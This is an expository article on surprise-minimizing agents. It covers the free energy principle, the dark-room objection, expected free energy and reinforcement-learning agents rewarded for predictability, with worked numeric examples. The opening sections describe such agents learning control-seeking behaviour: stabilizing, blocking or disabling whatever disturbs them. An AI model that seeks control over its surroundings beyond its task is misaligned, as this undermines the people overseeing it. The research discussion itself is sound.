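# Surprise-minimizing agents and the emergence of control-seeking behavior

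## What surprise and predictability mean for a learning agent

A surprise-minimizing agent is a system, living or artificial, that acts to keep its own experience predictable. The idea comes partly from neuroscience, where the free energy principle, which Karl Friston and others have developed since the 2000s, treats living things as systems that keep improbable sensations rare. It also comes from machine learning, where researchers have built programs that are rewarded only for how predictable their experience is. These programs often learn to steady, block or disable whatever disturbs them, rather than shut themselves in a dark room and stay there, as critics of the free energy principle argue such an agent should.

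### Surprise and entropy

In this literature, the surprise of an event that happens is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A certain event has a surprise of zero, and surprise grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. In *The free energy principle for action and perception*, a mathematical review, Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) use "surprisal" instead, remarking that the word "surprise" "has caused much confusion" because the quantity is unrelated to the feeling.

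With logarithms to base 2, surprise is measured in bits, and a fair coin gives exactly 1 bit on every toss, whichever side lands up. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads gives 0.15 bits and tails gives 3.32. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. This average is the entropy, which measures how spread out the possibilities are. A coin with two heads has zero entropy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) defines the entropy of a system's states the same way, as expected surprisal.

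Surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on the coin. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that the lopsided coin is fair. Every toss then gives it 1 bit of surprise, while an agent with an accurate model gets 0.47 bits on average. The difference of 0.53 bits is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The agent can remove the 0.53 bits by learning the coin's bias, but it can remove the other 0.47 only by switching to a different coin or not tossing one.

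### Reinforcement learning and intrinsic reward

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that picks the action, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game of Tetris. Most algorithms also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, gives the example of γ = 0.99, at which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

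Discounting matters a good deal for an agent that minimizes surprise. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), an experimental study of such agents, describes a robot that builds a shelter against changing weather. The half-built shelter is unfamiliar, so surprise rises at first and falls only once the robot is inside. A robot with a very low discount factor γ would give that later drop so little weight that it would have no reason to start building.

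Rewards usually come from outside the agent, as a game score does. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent's own software computes from the agent's experience, with no task score. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the usual combination as r = rᵉ + β rⁱ, where rᵉ is the outside (extrinsic) reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β is the weight on the intrinsic reward. Most work on intrinsic reward has gone into novelty seeking, the reverse of surprise minimization.

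*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known test of novelty seeking. Its agents received a reward of −log p of the next observation, given the current observation and the action, so they got more reward for more surprising observations. They had no other reward in any of the 54 environments, 48 of which were Atari games, yet one version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, losing every life resets the wall to its opening pattern. The agent has seen that pattern many times and predicts it well, so it gets little reward there and learns to stay alive.

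The same reward fails near a source of pure noise. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the expected reward for a random event is the entropy of that event, so the reward never disappears. They tested the standard example, a television that shows unpredictable pictures. Their agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal, which it never did without curiosity but usually learned to do every time with it. When they added a television to the maze and an action that switched the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although in very long runs some agents still came to reach the goal consistently.

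*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures the damage in a much simpler world, a grid of 30 by 30 cells in which some cells always show the same pattern and others show new noise on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for raw prediction error had a model with an average error of 7.11 on the learnable cells, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. Five runs in a toy world are thin evidence about curiosity in general, but the result is in the predicted direction.

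Hou and colleagues attribute the failure to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, which in the coin example is the 0.53 bits that come from a wrong model, but not aleatoric uncertainty, the 0.47 bits that come from the coin's own randomness. They propose rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions, which stops when there is nothing left to learn, but they still describe exploration near a noisy television as an open problem. Giving the agent a remote control does not help either. In the test worlds of *CIG* (2026), the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears, and each press of the button produces something new.

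Berseth and colleagues reverse the sign of this reward. Their agent receives log p of the state it has reached, so the most probable states give the highest reward, and the agent does better to get away from a television full of noise or switch it off. They also use a different probability. Burda uses the probability of the next observation given the present one, while Berseth uses a density model, which estimates how likely each state is from the states the agent has visited so far in the episode. The two measures give different results for a wall clock. The next position of its hands follows from the present position, so the clock is hardly surprising on Burda's measure. Over twelve hours, however, the hands pass through every position equally often, so a density model cannot give any position a high probability. On Berseth's measure, even perfectly regular change counts as disorder, and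 an agent would get more reward if the clock stopped.

### State, observation and belief

In the examples so far, the agent could see everything that matters, but usually it can't. The state is how the world is, the observation is what the agent senses, and the belief is the probability the agent assigns to each possible state, given everything it has observed and done. Murphy's example is a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. A door may look the same in a dozen places in the maze, so the agent's belief is spread over all of them until a later observation rules most of them out.

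Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, illustrate the difference between predictable observations and certain beliefs with an agent in a field with a tree and a goat. While the agent chops down the tree, the goat wanders out of view. The goat is still part of the state, but the agent no longer observes it and becomes less certain where it is. If the goat could now be in any of sixteen places with equal probability, the agent's belief about its location has an entropy of 4 bits, even though the agent's view remains predictable. Looking away therefore helps an agent that minimizes the surprise of its observations, but hurts one that minimizes the entropy of its beliefs.

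### Free energy

An agent with only observations to go on has trouble computing its surprise, because the probability of an observation is a sum over every state of the world that could have caused it. Buckley and colleagues note that this sum is often out of reach. Free energy is a substitute that the agent can compute. Write o for the observation, s for the hidden state and q(s) for the agent's current belief. Then

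F = −log p(o) + D( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ).

The first term of the free energy is the surprise. The second is the divergence between the current belief and the belief that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, would give. Since a divergence is never negative, free energy is never smaller than surprise, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on surprise. The agent can compute free energy without knowing either term separately, because their sum equals the average of log q(s) − log p(s, o) under the belief q, which requires only the belief and a model of how states and observations occur together.

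Suppose an agent's model gives a probability of 0.1 to the television in the flat being on. The agent hears voices with probability 0.9 when the set is on and 0.1, from the neighbours, when it is off. If the agent now hears voices, their probability under the model is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the surprise is 2.47 bits. Bayes' rule puts the chance that the set is on at 0.5. While the agent's belief stays at 0.1, its divergence from this posterior adds 0.53 bits, and the free energy is 3.00 bits. Changing the belief to 0.5 reduces the free energy to 2.47 bits. No other belief can reduce it further, because the agent still hears the voices and the model still gives them a low probability.

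To go further the agent has to hear something else. If it switches the set off and silence follows, an observation with a probability of 0.82, free energy can drop to 0.29 bits. This is why the theory covers perception and action with one quantity: perception brings the belief into line with the observation, and action changes the observation. (Choosing between longer plans takes a further quantity, expected free energy, which applies the idea to observations that have not happened yet.)

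The agent could also revise its model. After many noisy evenings, it might assign a probability of 0.9 to the television being on. Voices would then have a probability of 0.82 and carry 0.29 bits of surprise, as silence did before, even though nobody has touched the television. Getting used to the noise reduces surprise as much as ending it does. An agent that could get used to anything would therefore have little reason to act, so the theory needs some expectations that stay fixed.

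### Homeostasis and the set point

Living things have such expectations. Homeostasis keeps a quantity such as body temperature near a fixed value, called the set point, despite disturbances. A household thermostat does the same for a room. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a fish, which is usually in water and does not survive long in places where a fish is unlikely to be found. A fish on dry land cannot save itself by learning to expect dry land. In their account, some of an organism's expectations act as its desires, and the organism has to act because perception alone cannot meet them.

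In the simplest case, minimizing surprise is exactly the same as holding a set point. Suppose the model's probability for room temperature is a bell curve centred on a set point of 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The surprise at temperature T, measured in natural logarithms, is then (T − 20)²/2 plus a constant. Being two degrees too warm adds 2 units of surprise, and being four degrees too warm adds 8.

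An agent of Berseth's kind gets its set point from its own history rather than having one built in. Its density model is fitted to the states it has visited, so the centre of the curve moves to wherever the agent has been. If the flat has been at 14 degrees since the episode began, surprise is lowest at 14 degrees, and turning up the heating lowers the reward, at least for a while.

### Four ways to lower surprise

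If the volume of a living-room television jumps up and down without warning, someone who wants a predictable evening can respond in four ways.

| Way | What happens to the disturbance | The television |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The agent leaves it | Go for a walk until the programme ends |
| Stabilizing | The agent counteracts it | Sit with the remote control and correct the volume at every jump |
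| Blocking | The agent shuts it out | Read in the next room and close the door |
| Disabling | The agent stops its source | Pull out the plug |

Stabilizing, blocking and disabling are forms of control-seeking, which means acting to gain influence over the surroundings, whatever the final goal. Hiding is not, because it leaves the surroundings unchanged. The difference between hiding and blocking can be small. A robot that walks into a shelter it finds is hiding, while one that builds the shelter is blocking.

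Stabilizing the volume, unplugging the set, walking away and closing the door can all end in much the same quiet, but they differ in the effort they take and in what happens to the set. Stabilizing takes work for as long as the volume keeps jumping, whereas unplugging takes a moment. If the person walks away or closes the door, the set is still running, and a person who keeps track of the programme as well as the noise grows less and less sure of what is on. The definition of surprise does not determine which of these outcomes to prefer, so we still need to explain which of the four actions an agent learns when predictability is its only reward, and why.

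## The dark-room objection: an agent that avoids surprise should hide

Critics of the free energy principle argue that an agent that seeks only predictability should hide. Faced with a television whose volume keeps jumping, it could fix the volume or unplug the set, but it would do at least as well to find a place where nothing happens and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, argues that anyone who wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room "and never come out". Since that would not work for a living thing, he concludes that perception and action must have some further purpose. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (Brains Blog, 2015) describes the worry as a fatal attraction to "quiet dark corners", where sad predictions of darkness, silence and no food all come true.

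The dark-room objection applies to predictive processing theories in general, including the free energy principle. These theories hold that the brain constantly predicts its input and works to reduce prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual input. The free energy principle is the most ambitious of them because it extends the idea from brains to all living things.

### Where the objection came from

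The idea that the brain predicts its input is older than the dark-room objection. In 1992 the mathematician David Mumford proposed that a higher area of the cortex sends a lower one its best reconstruction of what the lower area is registering, and that the lower area sends back only the features the reconstruction missed. Neither the abstract of that paper, *On the Computational Architecture of the Neocortex II*, nor his later summary of the theory in *Work on Biology and Psychophysics of Vision* contains an early form of the objection. Both describe how the cortex interprets signals, whereas the objection applies only to an agent that also chooses which signals to receive.

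The objection does apply once the same principle has to explain action, as it does in Friston's work. *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (Friston, 2010) quotes and answers four of the puzzles that Chris Thornton, an early critic, raised about that work. None concerns a dark room, though in one Thornton already argues that minimizing surprise provides the explanation and that free energy adds nothing to it. Later critics cite a 2012 dialogue between Friston, Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark for the name "dark-room problem".

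In *The Dark Room Problem* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2020), the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone restate the objection. They describe prediction-error minimization as a goal that an agent can "hack". A dark, soundproofed room with a comfortable seat is about as predictable as experience gets, so a mind with only this goal should find its deepest motivations fulfilled there. Yet people find several hours in such a room boring and weeks unbearable. Sun and Firestone accept that predictive processing has taught psychologists a good deal, but they doubt that a single principle can explain everything the mind does.

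### The argument step by step

The philosopher Andrew Sims (2017) presents the objection as a modus tollens in *The Problems with Prediction*: the theory implies that animals seek out dark rooms, they don't, so the theory is wrong about what drives action. The first premise depends on several assumptions, and each of the main replies denies one of them.

1. An agent does everything it does in order to lower its surprise. What Sims calls mixed theories deny this, by adding drives of another kind such as simple reward-seeking.
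2. The surprise that matters is the surprise of the agent's observations. Rhinehart and colleagues start from a different quantity, the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which grows as an agent in a dark room loses track of the world outside.
3. No place is less surprising than a dark room. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), deny this, because living things have firm inborn expectations about the state of their own bodies.
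4. The agent can reach a dark room, and the room stays dark. Berseth and colleagues deny this for disorderly worlds, where an agent has to work for its predictability.
5. Nothing the agent could do outside would repay the surprise of leaving. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, deny this, because exploring now can reduce prediction error in the long term.
6. So the agent should go into a dark room and stay there.
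7. Living things don't do that. Andrés Gómez Emilsson questions even this, in a view that SSC Podcast (2021) relates: sitting quietly in a dark room can be wonderful, as the Buddha's accounts of bliss in meditation suggest.
8. So living things do not act only to lower their surprise.

The dark-room objection assumes that an agent seeks only to avoid surprise. This is true of a program whose only reward is predictability, because its designers built it that way. For such a program, the objection becomes a prediction that it will hide in a dark room. The prediction is not absurd, since a program does not starve, and an experimenter can test it by building the rooms.

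### Two rooms

Suppose an agent spends each step in one of two rooms. The lit room shows one of eight equally likely pictures, so each picture has a probability of 1/8 and a surprise of 3 bits. The dark room gives the same observation every time, with a probability of 1 and a surprise of 0. Over a hundred steps, the agent would accumulate 300 bits of surprise in the lit room and none in the dark room. No later step can offset the surprise from a step in the lit room, so staying in the dark room minimizes total surprise however far ahead the agent looks. Studying the pictures doesn't help, because even an agent with a perfect model of the lit room would average 3 bits of surprise per step there.

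The example assumes that the dark room is easy to reach. If it were ten steps away, down a corridor with 32 equally likely sights at every step, each step of the walk would add 5 bits of surprise. The walk would total 50 bits, compared with 30 for ten more steps in the lit room. The agent would make up the difference within seven steps of arriving, but an agent that discounts the future steeply would not set out. With a per-step discount factor γ, the walk lowers total discounted surprise only if γ is above about 0.91.

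In this example, nothing outside disturbs the dark room. If a storm made sixteen different noises equally likely at every step, the agent's surprise there would be 4 bits per step, and it would face less surprise among the pictures. The agent also doesn't need to eat or recharge a battery.

Finally, the agent's model already covers both rooms, whereas an agent with a density model of Berseth's kind has to learn them. Suppose it has spent 80 steps in the lit room and seen each picture ten times. It estimates probabilities by counting, adding one to the count of each of the nine possible observations so that none has a probability of zero. Darkness then has a probability of 1/89, so the first step into the dark room carries a surprise of 6.5 bits, compared with about 3 for staying in the lit room. The surprise of another step in the dark falls below 3 bits only after twelve steps there. An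 agent that looked one step ahead would therefore stay in whichever room it started in.

Machine-learning researchers have since given the dark room a formal definition. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, train two policies that take turns at controlling one agent, one seeking surprise and the other avoiding it. For each state s of the world they consider the emission entropy H(p(O | S = s)), which measures how spread out the agent's observations O are while the world is in that state. A state is a dark room if its emission entropy is the lowest of any state:

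H(p(O | S = s)) = min over all states s′ of H(p(O | S = s′)).

In the example, the emission entropies are 3 bits and 0 bits, so the dark room meets the formal definition. The room does not have to be dark, since a brightly lit white wall qualifies as long as it never changes. It does not need zero entropy either. If the lowest emission entropy in a world is 3 bits per step, the place with that entropy is the dark room. The definition also leaves out the agent's model and needs, so a free-energy theorist would not accept that a dark room in this sense is the least surprising place for an animal to be.

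Fickinger and colleagues also prove that if no two states ever produce the same observation, the entropy of everything the agent observes is the average emission entropy of the states it visits plus the entropy of the visits themselves. If an agent uses a single density model for everything it sees and splits its time evenly between the two rooms, its average surprise is 2.5 bits, of which 1.5 come from what the rooms show and 1 from dividing its time between them. If it spends only one step in nine in the dark room, its average surprise is 3.17 bits, compared with 3 bits if it never goes there. The dark room therefore lowers average surprise only if the agent spends enough of its time there, and staying permanently lowers it most. For their main theorem, the researchers assume that a dark room lies within a fixed number of steps of every state. In the test worlds that contained empty rooms,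 an agent of Berseth's kind preferred to stay in them.

### Hunger, curiosity and self-prediction

Most people's first reply to the dark room is that a person would get hungry and leave. Sun and Firestone agree, but they ask why minimizing prediction error should make anyone leave, since hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who says of lying there with his eyes shut, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Klein also sides with them on motivation in his own comment on the exchange.

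Whether hunger is surprising depends on the measure, however. An agent can predict its hunger from one moment to the next, but steadily growing hunger would become more and more surprising under a density model, because it keeps reaching levels that the agent has never experienced. An agent rewarded on Berseth's measure would have a reason to eat, if its state included its hunger. Klein's point holds against theories in which surprise depends on how well the agent could predict each observation.

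Curiosity looks like a better reply. Leaving the room raises prediction error for a while, but what the agent learns outside may reduce it later. Sun and Firestone grant that this could explain some exploration, but they doubt that it explains dancing, riding rollercoasters, giving to charity or reading poetry. In a second article, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, they add the person who rereads a poem she knows well and the terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip of a lifetime, neither of whom has much predicting left to improve. They also ask whether the long term means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. Unless the theorist fixes the period in advance, almost any behaviour will fit the theory.

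Sun and Firestone take Friston's reply most seriously. He argues that people predict themselves as well as the world, and they do not expect to linger in dark rooms, so staying in one produces a large prediction error that leaving removes. Sun and Firestone concede that this explains why the agent leaves the room, but object that the same reasoning could explain any behaviour. They compare it with a dispute over behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that children imitate the noise of cars though nobody rewards them for it, B. F. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that self-reinforcement was either false or an explanation of every possible behaviour, and so of none. "We dance because we predict that we won't stand still" seems to have the same problem. The comparison is fair when a theorist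 adds an expectation after seeing the behaviour. It is much weaker when there is independent evidence for the expectation, as there is for a body temperature near 37 degrees.

Another difficulty is explaining why an agent acts to make a prediction true instead of revising it. On the usual account, a thirsty person drinks because she wants to end her thirst and believes that water will end it. Predictive processing replaces the desire and the belief with one prediction, that she will drink, which she then makes true. As with the noisy television, revising the prediction would also remove the error, so the theory needs a prediction that cannot be revised. But hunger strikers refuse food, and people who learn that their water is unsafe refuse to drink it, and they seem to do so by revising the prediction that they will eat or drink. If exceptions were built into the prediction from birth, they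 would have to cover religious fasts that no one could know about then.

In the second article, Sun and Firestone address the reply that bodily needs would drive an agent out of the dark room. Their "Homeostatic Room" meets all of those needs, with a drip that supplies the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and so on. An agent that expects only a well-regulated body should be content there, yet they doubt anyone would stay. This is an intuition about an imaginary case, not a finding, but in this room hunger can't explain why someone would leave. If the theorist adds expectations of friends and mountain walks, Sun and Firestone object that these are desires under another name, since an ascetic would need a different list.

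They also describe predictions that people try to defeat. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on him. If people act to make their predictions come true, the expectation should make him drink more, and his friends, who now expect it too, should encourage him.

### Three concerns in one

Sims argues that the dark-room objection combines three concerns that critics often fail to separate. The first is about the niche, the surroundings an organism is supposed to seek. If an animal minimizes surprise but does not seek the dark room, the theory has to specify where it does go and why. The second is about exploration, since an animal that sought only what it expected would settle somewhere suitable and then do little else. Sims takes his examples from the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. On this account, a wolf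 that meets a sudden glut of deer should eat no more than usual, and a woman who has been poor all her life should turn down a winning lottery ticket, because wealth would be a rare state for her. The third concern is that a theory free to attribute any expectation it needs may be true by definition and so lack empirical content.

Answering one of these concerns tends to raise another. Inborn expectations can specify a niche, but they leave play and opportunism unexplained. Attributing those to deeper expectations supplied by evolution invites the charge of emptiness again. Mixed theories avoid these problems by letting something other than surprise drive action, but Sims expects few predictive-processing theorists to choose them, because they give up the unity that made the theory attractive. He does not regard emptiness as fatal, since a very general principle can still usefully constrain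 theories of particular mechanisms.

The charge of emptiness does not apply to an artificial agent, because its density model is software and anyone can compute what will surprise it before it acts. It is still an open question where the agent will settle and whether it will do anything once it is there.

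## The free-energy reply: living things do not expect a dark room

Defenders of the free energy principle accept that a dark room is predictable, but they argue that it is still surprising. A creature that needs food and warmth has a model in which a long stay in a dark, empty room is improbable. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) present this reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

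### The 2012 dialogue

Thornton poses a dilemma for the claim that animals reduce surprise. If an agent can reinterpret its input freely, it can always avoid surprise, and the claim is true by definition. For example, someone who arrives at a football match and finds the players running round the edge of the pitch can stop being surprised by deciding that it is an athletics meeting. If the agent instead interprets nothing and only counts how often each sensation occurs, the claim is no longer true by definition, but it implies that the agent should block its senses or head for the nearest dark room.

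Friston replies that an agent has limited freedom to choose its model, because the model includes its body. Eyes that respond only to certain wavelengths, for instance, embody an assumption about what light there will be. Learning adjusts the model over a lifetime and evolution adjusts it over generations, so when an animal enters a dark room, its evolutionary history has already largely determined how surprising the room will be.

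He makes the point by distinguishing two entropies. H(s) is the entropy of the sensations alone, and a dark room brings it close to zero. H(s | m) is the average surprise of those sensations under the agent's model m, and it can be high even when H(s) is zero. If a model gives darkness a probability of 1 in 1,024 at each step, unbroken darkness carries 10 bits of surprise per step, although nothing in the room changes. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* dismisses the whole problem on this ground as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

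Friston mentions troglophiles, animals adapted to living in caves, and argues that a dark-room agent can exist only if it can survive in the dark indefinitely. He says this is a deliberate tautology, like the one in natural selection, where the survivors are the ones fit to survive.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, whom Sun and Firestone quote, ties the expected states to homeostasis. On his reading, the dark room lowers free energy only for a while, because the body's needs build up and eventually someone cuts off the gas. The long-run average is what matters, much as a trait can be adaptive without helping its owner at every moment.

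### Expected free energy, term by term

The dialogue leaves open how an agent weighs a quiet moment now against hunger later. Active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with action, does this with expected free energy, which scores a plan by the observations it is likely to bring. For one future step,

G = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[D( q(s | o) ‖ q(s) )] − E[D( q(θ | s, o) ‖ q(θ) )].

E is the average over what the agent predicts will happen if it follows the plan, and the agent prefers plans with a low total G. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) gives the first two terms. The third term appears when the agent is also unsure about its model, whose adjustable numbers are written θ.

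The first term contains the prior preference p̃(o), a probability distribution over the observations the agent expects to make and therefore acts to bring about. This distribution doesn't change with the agent's forecasts. The second term is the information gain about states, or how far an observation is likely to shift the agent's belief about the hidden state. The third is the information gain about the model. Both information terms have a minus sign, so a plan scores better if the agent expects to learn from it.

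Suppose the agent from the two-room example now senses whether it is fed or hungry, as well as what it sees. Its prior preference gives darkness a probability of 1/2 and each of the eight pictures 1/16, so the surprise is 1 bit for darkness and 4 bits for a picture. The dark room therefore keeps its advantage of 3 bits per step. The preference gives being fed a probability of 63/64, for a surprise of 0.02 bits, and being hungry 1/64, for a surprise of 6 bits. The only food is in the lit room, and one step there keeps the agent fed for that step and the next ten. The agent starts in the dark room with enough food to stay fed for ten steps.

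Over a hundred steps, an agent that stays in the dark accumulates 640 bits of surprise, because it is hungry for ninety of those steps, while an agent that stays in the lit room accumulates 402. Hunger has reversed the earlier result. Klein's remark that hunger is easy to predict no longer matters, because this surprise comes from the agent's preference and not from its forecast. Hunger adds 6 bits to every hungry step even if the agent forecasts it perfectly. An agent that looks only one step ahead will leave on the eleventh step, when staying would add 7 bits and going to eat would add 4.02.

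A third plan does better than both. If the agent lives in the dark and goes out to eat on every eleventh step, its total surprise is 129 bits. The preference for being fed makes it leave the room for only nine steps in a hundred. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* attributes the solution of the dark-room problem to prior preferences, since a human does not expect to spend long periods in the dark, "although a bat might". That solution needs a preference about darkness itself as well as one about food.

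The information terms can make the lit room attractive to an agent that is not hungry. The table gives the penalty for a single step, in bits.

| Situation | Cost under the preferences | Information about the state | Information about the model | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room, fed | 1.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Dark room, hungry | 7.00 | 0 | 0 | 7.00 |
| Lit room, pictures are noise | 4.02 | 0 | 0 | 4.02 |
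| Lit room, pictures are noise, but the agent doesn't know if all eight are in use or only four | 4.02 | 0 | 0.31 | 3.71 |
| Lit room, each picture shows which of eight places the food is in now | 4.02 | 3 | 0 | 1.02 |

If the food moves at random among eight places and the picture shows where it is, each look gives the agent 3 bits of information, which exactly offsets the penalty for the pictures. A fed agent then has no reason to prefer the dark. The second term gives no value to pictures that are pure noise, so it does not draw the agent to a noisy television. The third term is small here and soon disappears. It is worth 0.31 bits on the agent's first look, but after ten looks the agent is practically certain how many pictures there are, and the lit room's penalty is again the full 4.02 bits.

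### Where the information terms come from

Much depends on those two minus signs. Seth and colleagues reply to Sun and Firestone that exploring now brings benefits later, and this reply relies on the exploratory terms. They argue that these terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics, whereas other theories have to add them separately.

Three of the four people who signed that letter had already examined the claim in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which gives it much less support. Millidge and colleagues applied ordinary free energy, with its terms unchanged, to observations that have not happened yet. They call the result the free energy of the future, and information gain increases it. An agent that minimizes it pursues its preferences "while trying to explore as little as possible". In the two-room example, the lit room with informative pictures again scores 4.02 bits against 1.02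 for the dark room, where lower is better, and a fed agent stays where it is.

They also show that expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain, so the drive to explore is there "by construction". Because of this subtraction, expected free energy usually lies below the expected surprise (1.02 bits against 4.02 in the last row of the table), whereas ordinary free energy is an upper bound on surprise. A plan can therefore lower expected free energy without lowering surprise.

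Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between what the agent predicts will happen and what it wants to happen. It yields the same information gain from a starting point that is easier to justify. But an agent that minimizes it also favors observations that are random even when the state is known. In the example, the agent rates eight meaningless pictures as highly as eight informative ones, and both as highly as the dark, which brings back some of the noisy-television problem.

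*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) continues work on the derivation and distinguishes two settings. In one, all the published formulas for expected free energy follow from a single definition, but nobody has justified that definition, and the agent can only have preferences over observations that some mixture of states could produce. For example, an agent whose thermometer is randomly off by a degree or so cannot consistently prefer that it always reads exactly 20. In the other setting, a justification exists but covers only two of the formulas. It is therefore unproven that minimizing surprise by itself makes an agent explore. The theory does have a well-defined objective, and an agent that follows it will explore because exploration was included in that objective.

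### Optimistic expectations

Another difficulty is that the prior preference is false. An agent that is often hungry but expects to be fed 63 times in 64 has a poor model of its own life. Baltieri and Buckley (2019) studied the dark room problem with a simulated agent in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, and they see no fault in this. They trace the paradox to the belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world, which they associate with traditional computational theories of the mind. A dark room would be ideal for an agent whose model only had to be accurate. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 14 has a very inaccurate "expectation", and that error is why it turns on the heat.

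Van de Cruys and colleagues call this inaccuracy optimism and argue that it is useful. An animal goes on expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, which keeps it foraging. Whether an agent acts on an expectation or gives it up depends on precision, the agent's confidence in the expectation. Suppose the agent expects 20 degrees and its thermometer reads 14. If the expectation has nine times the weight of the reading, the combined estimate is 19.4 degrees. The reading still conflicts with this estimate, so the agent turns on the heating. With the weights reversed, the estimate is 14.6 degrees, and the agent accepts that the room is cold. The expectation works like a goal in the first case and like a belief in the second, although only the relative weights have changed.

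Van de Cruys and colleagues use this to explain the hunger striker. They suggest that social or ideological expectations have temporarily gained more precision than the body's. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz and then does badly may lose confidence in that expectation until it becomes an ordinary, revisable belief about her ability. Van de Cruys and colleagues also cite placebo studies in which people's relief varied with how confident the experimenters had made them. These studies are good evidence that confident expectations change the body's responses, but weaker evidence that expectations can fully replace desires as an explanation, since a placebo patient also wants the pain to stop.

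In their rejoinder, Sun and Firestone dismiss optimism as desire under another name. They also reply to Seth and colleagues that the long-term account can model eye movements and the swimming of bacteria, but that the dispute is about art, adventure and charity. Seth and colleagues had conceded that the account might not explain rollercoasters and poetry "in the details" and had called such behaviour rare, but Sun and Firestone consider it central to human life.

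### Rewards under another name

The critics are right about the first term of expected free energy. Any table of rewards can be converted to a prior preference by raising 2 to the power of each reward and dividing by the total. An agent that minimizes the first term under that preference makes the same choices as one that maximizes the rewards. The 63-to-1 preference for being fed is equivalent to a reward of 5.98 points for being fed and none for being hungry. Without the information terms, calling the agent surprise-minimizing adds nothing to calling it reward-maximizing.

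Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) describe predictive processing as anti-Humean because the theory is meant to explain action with beliefs alone, whereas David Hume held that beliefs move nobody to act without a desire. Expected free energy makes the anti-Humean position hard to maintain because it separates the forecast, q, from the preference, p̃. This separation lets the theory explain why a man who expects to drink too much, but prefers not to, leaves his money at home. However, a forecast and a preference that can disagree look very much like a belief and a desire.

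The other half of the objection is that preferences can be made to fit any behaviour. In the dialogue, Thornton imagines four robot cameras at a football match when a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. All four minimize surprise, and they differ only in how they assign probabilities.

- MIN1 works from how light falls on solid objects. It finds pink unlikely and moves about to sharpen the edge of the blob, crashing into a barrier on the way.
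- MIN2 expects images made of blobs, so it does nothing.
- MIN3 expects texture, and wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- MIN4 understands football well enough to see that there is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

Friston replies that of all possible cameras only one has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. As Thornton describes the cameras, though, the one with the least surprise is MIN2, and a designer who wanted footage of the match would reject it. Clark grants that selection would narrow the choice, but he points out that someone first has to specify the cameras' job and the period over which to average, and he cannot find either in the theory. When he asks whether "reduce surprise, live longer" is a tautology, Friston answers "Yes and no". He says it is a truism that things that last keep to unsurprising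 states, but the free energy bound explains how they do so, which is by perceiving.

Ten years later Friston and colleagues were more forthright, calling the principle "(almost) tautological" and, as a mathematical statement, not falsifiable. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which lets a physicist work out the path of a particular throw but does not tell anyone how to throw a ball. A specific model of a specific creature can still be falsified. Van de Cruys and colleagues similarly claim that once the theorist has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else has to follow. They add that ordinary psychological explanations, such as "we give to charity because we want to be charitable", are just as circular.

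Sun and Firestone find the appeal to a framework "a little too clever". Even if a framework can't be falsified, we can ask which parts of the mind it helps to explain, and they object that neither reply indicates what should raise or lower confidence in it. Klein goes further in *What do predictive coders want?*, arguing that the solutions offered within predictive coding are either at odds with the evidence or impossible to compute in practice, and that the free energy principle may escape the problem only as a highly idealized model that is literally false.

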